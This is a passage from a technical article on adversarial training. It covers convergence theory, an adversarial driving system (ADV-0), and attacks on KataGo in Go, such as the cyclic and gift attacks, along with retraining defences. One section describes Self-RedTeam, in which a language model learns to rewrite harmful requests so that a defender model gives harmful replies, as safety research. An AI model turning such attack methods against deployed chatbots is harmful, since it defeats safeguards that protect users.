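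- The width of the hidden layer grows in proportion to n³/d, where n is the number of training inputs and d is the number of values in each input. For 1,000 inputs of 100 numbers each, that is about 10 million hidden units, ignoring other factors. The networks that Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained on Kuhn poker had 128.
- The players use exact gradients over a fixed set of inputs.

The theorem does not cover Markov games, because its loss adds up payoffs over a fixed list of inputs, while in a Markov game the policies determine which states occur. This can destroy the hidden convexity, as it does for the wrestler facing a shover. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list Pinto and colleagues' robot training as a possible application and suggest that suitable regularisation could produce the structure, but don't prove it. They leave Markov games and learning from partial feedback as open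 questions.

### Noisy gradients and an attacker that stops early

Suppose the victim in rock-paper-scissors takes steps of size h, using gradient estimates that are right on average but have total variance s². Its attacker wins d less per game than a best response would. By the same calculation as before, the victim's squared distance from the equal mix changes on average by at most

−2h(Expl(x) − d) + h²(2 + s²)

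per step. That squared distance starts at no more than 2/3 and can't fall below zero. Averaging over T steps therefore gives

average exploitability ≤ d + h(2 + s²)/2 + 1/(3hT).

Noise slows training but doesn't prevent it. With exact gradients and a perfect attacker, a step size of 0.05 brings the bound down to 0.1 after about 133 steps. With s² = 98, the victim needs a step size of 0.001 and about 6,700 steps to reach the same bound.

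Bias in the gradient estimates is a more lasting problem, because it doesn't average out. If the estimates are off by a vector of length b on average, the bound rises by up to 0.82b, however small the steps are. PPO's estimates usually have some bias because they rely on a value network that is never exact. Kalogiannis and colleagues had to allow for inexact gradients even in their tabular theorem for convex Markov games, because their penalty depends on both players' policies and neither player can estimate its gradient exactly unless the players share those policies.

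The attacker's shortfall d also stays in the bound however long training lasts. In multi-step games, the 2020 proof by Daskalakis and colleagues requires an average shortfall of about ε² for accuracy ε. Ignoring constants, an average shortfall of 0.01 gives an accuracy of only about 0.1.

A shortfall distorts testing as well. Let α\* be a best response to a finished victim π, and let α̂ be the attacker that the tester managed to train. If V(π, α̂) = V(π, α\*) + d, then

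measured exploitability = −V(π, α̂) = −V(π, α\*) − d = Expl(π) − d.

The measurement therefore understates the true exploitability by d. For example, suppose the tester's attacker has learned to pull only 70% of the time against the wrestler that always braces. The wrestler's value is then 2.26, so its measured exploitability is −2.26. Its true exploitability is −1.82, so d is 0.44.

This error can reverse a comparison between two defences. If victim A measures better than victim B by m, A is actually more robust only if its attacker's shortfall exceeds that of B's attacker by less than m. A defence can therefore look robust just because it makes the victim hard to learn against. Training more attackers for longer and keeping the best one reduces the shortfall d, but the tester can't tell how much remains.

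### States that training rarely reaches

Starting episodes in every state keeps the mismatch coefficient finite, but this is practical only in a small game. Dividing each of the 24 numbers that describe a humanoid opponent's joints into ten levels gives 10²⁴ combinations, so a network has to generalise from the tiny fraction in its training samples.

Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, replace the number of states with a measure of how complex the value functions are. In their games, the transition probabilities may differ from those in training by a limited amount. Their learner keeps a set of candidate value functions that fit the data, picks the most optimistic one, and solves a matrix game in each state to get both players' policies. In a fraction p of episodes, it replaces one player's policy with an approximate best response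 to the other's, so that it reaches states a new opponent might seek out.

The general theorem requires the set of candidate functions to be closed, meaning that computing the worst-case value one step earlier from any candidate must give a function that is also in the set. It also requires coverage: worst-case play can visit any part of the state space at most a fixed multiple as often as past training did. This condition plays much the same role as a finite mismatch coefficient. Errors in solving the matrix games add to the bound in every episode.

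Zhou and Wei verify these conditions for some simpler classes of function, including linear functions of fixed features. If coverage comes only from the best-response episodes, total regret over K episodes grows roughly as K^(2/3). Average regret therefore falls roughly as K^(−1/3), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes about 1,000 times as many episodes. The linear theorem doesn't cover deep networks, because they learn their own features, but the general theorem would apply to any network proved to meet its conditions.

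Even low regret would not establish robustness. Regret here is the difference between the result when the two policies play each other and the game's equilibrium value. If both players in rock-paper-scissors always play rock, they tie every time and the regret is zero, but each policy has an exploitability of 1 because an opponent can always win by playing paper. Zhou and Wei acknowledge that their bound doesn't guarantee low exploitability, and they leave open the question of convergence to an equilibrium.

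### A worked case: ADV-0

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, a system that trains a simulated car against hostile traffic. In the idealised version, the attacker chooses a trajectory Y for the surrounding traffic. It tries to lower the car's return J(π, Y), but pays a penalty for departing from a model of ordinary traffic, G\_ref. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The attacker's best distribution is

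G\*(Y) ∝ G\_ref(Y) · exp(−J(π, Y)/τ).

Suppose another car normally keeps its lane 99% of the time and cuts in 1% of the time, and the victim's return is 50 when the car keeps its lane and 30 when it cuts in. With τ = 5 the attacker cuts in 36% of the time, and with τ = 2 more than 99% of the time. The attacker would never choose a manoeuvre that ordinary traffic never makes.

The convergence theorem assumes that the attacker finds this distribution exactly and that the trainer improves the car's policy exactly. Each update then multiplies the largest error in the state values by at most γ, as in Shapley's method, and the values converge to those of a unique equilibrium of the game with the penalty. The proof also lets the attacker respond to the car's current action, so it describes a game in which the attacker moves second. This is a cautious assumption for a defender, but it changes the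 game, just as moving second in rock-paper-scissors would let a player win every time.

The implemented system works differently:

1. A neural network proposes several trajectories for each traffic scene.
2. The system estimates the car's return against each one by comparing it with paths the car has recently taken in that scene. It doesn't simulate how the car would react.
3. It picks one trajectory at random, favouring those with low estimated returns, and trains the car on it with an ordinary deep reinforcement-learning method. The car's reward leaves out the KL penalty.
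4. It updates the network so that the more damaging of two trajectories becomes more likely, a technique called preference learning.

The exactness assumptions therefore fail for both players. The car also trains against a frozen attacker, and alternating training like this can cycle. The paper presents the theorem as describing the ideal game and the system as a tractable approximation to it.

One of its experiments measures part of the attacker's shortfall. Over 12,800 simulated drives, the quick estimate identified the more damaging of two trajectories 80% of the time. The car's average return was 29.9 under attacks selected by the quick estimate and 27.6 under attacks selected by full simulation. The shortfall d was therefore at least 2.3 on average, and possibly much more, because the network may never have proposed the best attack.

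The main tests used traffic scenes from real driving logs. The table averages results over six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and its last two columns also average over recorded traffic and four kinds of attack. CAT is an earlier adversarial training method that targets collisions.

| Car trained with | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, ADV-0's attacks | Crashes, all five tests | Return, all five tests |
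|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 38.7 |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 28.7% | 40.1 |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% | 42.3 |
| ADV-0 without preference learning | 16.7% | 31.7% | 25.8% | 42.7 |
| Full ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 24.0% | 46.1 |

The full system did best in every column, including ordinary traffic, so robustness did not visibly worsen ordinary driving in these tests. In a separate set of dangerous scenes from real logs, where traffic reacted to the car, the full system had a near-miss rate of 63%, compared with 90% for cars trained only on recorded traffic. The car still crashed in 29% of scenes under ADV-0's own attacks, though some of those crashes may have been unavoidable.

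Always choosing the most damaging trajectory worked less well than choosing with moderate randomness, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the car early in training. The theorems for a slow victim require an attacker close to a best response, so the method that worked better in practice fits them less well. None of the five long runs diverged over two million steps, but a run can stay stable without approaching an equilibrium.

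*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also gives a lower bound on the car's return in real traffic. The bound is the return under attack minus

√2 · γ · V\_max · √KL / (1 − γ),

where V\_max is the largest possible return and KL is the attacker's divergence from ordinary traffic. The paper reports a KL drift of 0.27 after two million steps. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 10, but the amount subtracted would be 66. The bound therefore gives no useful assurance at that level of divergence. It also assumes that the traffic model closely matches real traffic.

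### Self-play between language models

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots. Its method, Self-RedTeam, trains one language model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to provoke a mistake, the defender replies, and a classifier scores the result. The defender loses points for harmful replies and for refusing harmless requests, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Including harmless requests keeps the defender from learning to refuse everything.

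Their safety theorem has a short proof. Suppose a refusal always scores 0, and let v be the defender's average score at a Nash equilibrium. The defender could always refuse, so v is at least 0. If the defender averaged less than v on some prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. The defender therefore averages at least 0 on every possible prompt, which is the theorem's definition of safe.

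This result describes the defender if training reaches an equilibrium. It doesn't show that training will reach one, a limitation stated in the paper's appendix. The attacker and defender share one set of weights, and their rewards include terms outside the zero-sum game, such as a bonus for correct formatting.

Unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, the defender sees the attacker's prompt before it replies, so its best reply to that prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker uses it. If the defender stored a separate reply to each prompt in a table, it could correct one reply at a time and never have to undo a correction. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so correcting one reply may spoil another. There are also far too many prompts for any attacker to try them all.

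Liu, Jiang and colleagues used Self-RedTeam to train five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On models that had already had safety training, it cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. Attackers produced 17.8% more diverse attacks when they trained against a learning defender than when they trained against a fixed one. Against a fixed defender, they settled into a few patterns, such as requests about disinformation campaigns. These results support training both sides together, but they don't rule out a successful attack that nobody has tried.

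A successor, *MAGIC* (2026), treats the contest as a sequential game and proves a stronger property of the equilibrium defender. The earlier theorem concerns average scores, so one reply in ten could score −1 as long as the other nine scored +1. In *MAGIC*'s theorem, every reply the defender might give is safe. This makes sense for a defender that replies optimally to every prompt, since it would never give a reply that scored worse than a refusal. But a language model's output layer normally gives every possible next word some probability, so unless the software cuts off unlikely words, training can make a harmful reply very rare but not impossible.

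## How has adversarial training held up in Go?

Researchers can use Go to test adversarial training on an agent far stronger than most human players. The game also meets several of the theorems' conditions that robots and chatbots do not. Two players take turns placing stones, both see the whole board, and one wins exactly when the other loses. The number of positions is finite, though *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) puts it at about 10¹⁷².

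The agent is KataGo, which was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began attacking it. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search plays out likely continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. KataGo learns by playing against itself, training the network to predict the winner and the moves that the search favored. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. More search makes KataGo stronger, but the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits to play above human level, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

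### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a KataGo network from June 2022 and trained an attacker against it, as earlier researchers had done with simulated robots. The attacker could only place stones or pass. Its search used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, so the researchers needed to run that network on positions of their choice but did not need its weights. They trained the attacker first against weak early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

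The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It lured KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another attacker against the patched program.

The new attacker found the cyclic attack. In Go, a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group where the victim can surround it, and the victim does so with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the last empty points next to it and captures it. The victim could easily prevent this by capturing the small group in the middle first. But KataGo still estimates a high chance of winning, even many moves after the ring can no longer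 be saved.

This attacker won 97% of its games against the June 2022 network when the network used 4,096 visits, and 72% when it used 10 million. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers a partial explanation in a March 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by looking at the four points diagonally next to it, but that shortcut can fail when the group forms a ring. Rings are rare in self-play, so training does little to teach the network the exception. People tend to understand it after a few examples.

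### Training on positions from known attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples. This method is closer to retraining than to adversarial training, because the positions come from attacks that people have already found.

Adversarial training worked against the original attacker. By May 2023, KataGo was winning 94.1% of its games against that attacker while playing without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, and it then won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later attacked two newer networks. The table gives the victim's search setting for each result; the attackers always used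 600 visits. The last column compares the computing used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train its victim.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Victim's visits per move | Games the attacker won | Attacker's share of victim's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
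| May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, the victim gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. A group of the attacker's that had looked dead then survives. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in such positions don't change when he changes the repetition rule. That rule almost never affects the right move, so the network seems to have learned to ignore it. The mistake shows up within two or three moves,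 so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the cyclic mistake.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits dropped from 91% to 0% over 200 games. The cyclic attacker's rate at 4,096 visits dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker from May 2023 against the May 2024 network. The attacker learned to build larger, longer rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

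This last attacker also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against that network. The attacker trained specifically against the December network had won 27%, so the first test understated that network's weakness by at least eight percentage points.

The defence narrowed the weakness. The cyclic attacker that beat the December network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original attacker varied the shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because fewer shapes still worked against that network.

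### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also trained a victim and an attacker in turns, starting from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker:

1. Freeze the attacker and train the victim until its win rate stops rising. The victim plays 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it doesn't forget how to play normally.
2. Freeze the victim and train the attacker until it wins most games at a chosen level of search, or until it has used up its computing budget.
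3. Repeat for nine rounds.

With 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95% of games, but rarely in all of them. The final victim could beat every earlier attacker when it had at least 16 visits. The researchers then tested this victim against the attacker from the ninth round, which no victim had trained against, and against two attackers trained separately, without access to the intermediate victims.

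| Attacker | Victim's visits per move | Games the attacker won | Attacker's share of victim's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| First separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| First separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Second separate attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Second separate attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

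All three used cyclic attacks. The first separate attacker started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings, and it learned a ring-based attack independently. In this attack, the victim joins parts of its ring with a pattern that is normally hard to cut. The attacker threatens to cut it anyway, the victim defends the connection, and that defensive move lets the attacker capture the whole ring. The second separate attacker passes on its first few moves.

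The defence made little difference when little search was used. The first separate attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 chip). The original attacker had taken longer to learn to exploit the undefended network.

The defence helped much more at high search. Both separate attackers won almost no games at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended network. The ninth-round attacker still won often, but it had trained against the whole series of victims and took 7,337 GPU-days to train in total, compared with 2,223 for the original. An outsider would not normally have those intermediate victims to train against.

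The final victim may still be vulnerable to outside attackers. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search, so an attacker that seems stuck may still improve. The ninth-round attacker also found a strategy that works at 65,536 visits while training against at most 512.

The training that made the defended victim more robust also weakened its ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games against the June 2022 network it had started from. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in advance by giving attack games a much larger share of training than KataGo's developer did.

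Later victims kept beating earlier attackers, probably because games from every earlier round stayed in their training data. The attackers also generally kept beating earlier victims, even though their own training data no longer included games from previous rounds. The rounds therefore didn't cycle, as alternating best responses do in rock-paper-scissors. But the attackers kept finding new kinds of ring. They varied the size and position of the group inside, and some added fights in which the two sides repeatedly recapture a stone. A person who knows how to stop one version can stop nearly all of them, but the networks had to learn each version more or less separately.

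### Replacing the network

Several other leading Go programs have the same weakness. They all seem to use convolutional networks, whose layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn to evaluate a group by its local shape and fail to detect that the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program built around a vision transformer, a network whose layers can relate distant parts of the board directly.

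The transformer trained for 563 GPU-days and played at about the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

This weakness is therefore not limited to convolutional networks. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether transformers are harder to attack, because this one had far less training than KataGo. Training the attacker took 4.67 times as much computing as training the transformer, mostly for the original attack on KataGo. The extra training against the transformer alone took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's total. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem, but they suspect that self-play itself causes it.

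### Measuring robustness by cost

Nobody can compute a best response to KataGo, so Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness as the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games without using more computing per move than the victim. Any attack that works gives an upper limit on this amount, since another attack may need less. For a 50% win rate, this amount can't exceed what was used to train the victim, because an attacker could repeat the victim's training and win half its games.

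The tables give each attack's compute as a percentage of the victim's training compute, which can hide changes in the absolute amount. The original attack on the June 2022 network took 2,223 GPU-days, or 10% of the victim's training compute. The attack on the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days, about 65% more, but this was only 9% of the victim's training compute because KataGo had trained for much longer by then. The later attack also won less often at the same search setting of 4,096 visits, 75% of the time instead of 97%. The increase in compute and the lower win rate both suggest that the hand-made positions made KataGo harder to attack.

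However, an attacker that can start from an old attack needs much less compute. The final stage of training against the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the GPU-days used to train the victim.

Tseng and colleagues also measured how quickly the victim's results improve when it searches more. Extra search helped the defended victims less against their strongest attackers than against copies of themselves. Their other measure is whether a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point in a game the victim lost and reliably win it. All the defended victims failed this test, since even an amateur would know to capture the group inside the ring.

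### Why the theorems did not apply

These failures do not contradict the convergence proofs, because the training differed from the procedure in the proofs in almost every respect. The victim trained at length in each round instead of taking small steps, and some attackers were far from a best response. In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker never trained against a victim with more than 32 visits. Most of the victim's games were self-play, so its training did not aim only to improve its worst case. The players also used neural networks instead of tables and chose their moves by search.

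Even if training had met the conditions, the bound would have been too large to be useful. The 2020 bound of Daskalakis and colleagues grows with the number of states to the power 1.25, and for 10¹⁷² positions that factor alone is 10²¹⁵. By comparison, KataGo's main training run had played about 95 million games by mid-2026.

The experiment was also far from the theory. Algorithm 1 of Liu and colleagues needs 10,000 or more rounds to reach an accuracy of 0.1. The nine attackers in the experiment took an average of 568 GPU-days each, and they were not best responses. At one such attacker per round, 10,000 rounds would take 5.7 million GPU-days, about 137 times the whole training of the May 2024 network.

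The theory helps explain why the hand-made positions worked. Starting games from ring positions lowers the mismatch coefficient, though Wu did this on a tiny scale, in 0.08% of games. If a best-responding opponent spent 10% of its time in such positions, the coefficient would still be at least 125, and it would be infinite if some of the positions that mattered were never used to start a game.

Covering every kind of ring by hand is probably impossible. Wu points out that rings differ in size, the eyes they contain, the number of empty points next to each group, and whether the group inside can survive. These features combine into an enormous number of cases. He expects any one attacker to settle on one or two weaknesses more or less by chance and miss the others.

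Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Finding varied attacks with less compute would therefore allow many more rounds. Tseng and colleagues also suggest policy-space response oracles, which keep a growing collection of opponents, and defences that update the victim while attackers are still learning. Updating the victim this way would remove the fixed target that all of these attacks relied on.

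### KataGo since 2024

Wu said in the March 2026 interview that the added examples now let KataGo correctly evaluate the "vast majority" of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying research problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of features can always produce another mistake.

Since Tseng and colleagues' last tests, KataGo has released larger convolutional networks, in May 2024 and April 2026, and in September 2026 its developers reported that training was going well with new transformer models. These have been trained for much longer than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so they would be a better test of whether the design helps against attacks. Nobody seems to have published a newly trained attack on them, or on any other KataGo network released after May 2024. The project's own ratings don't show how well the networks resist such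 attacks, because they come only from games between KataGo networks.
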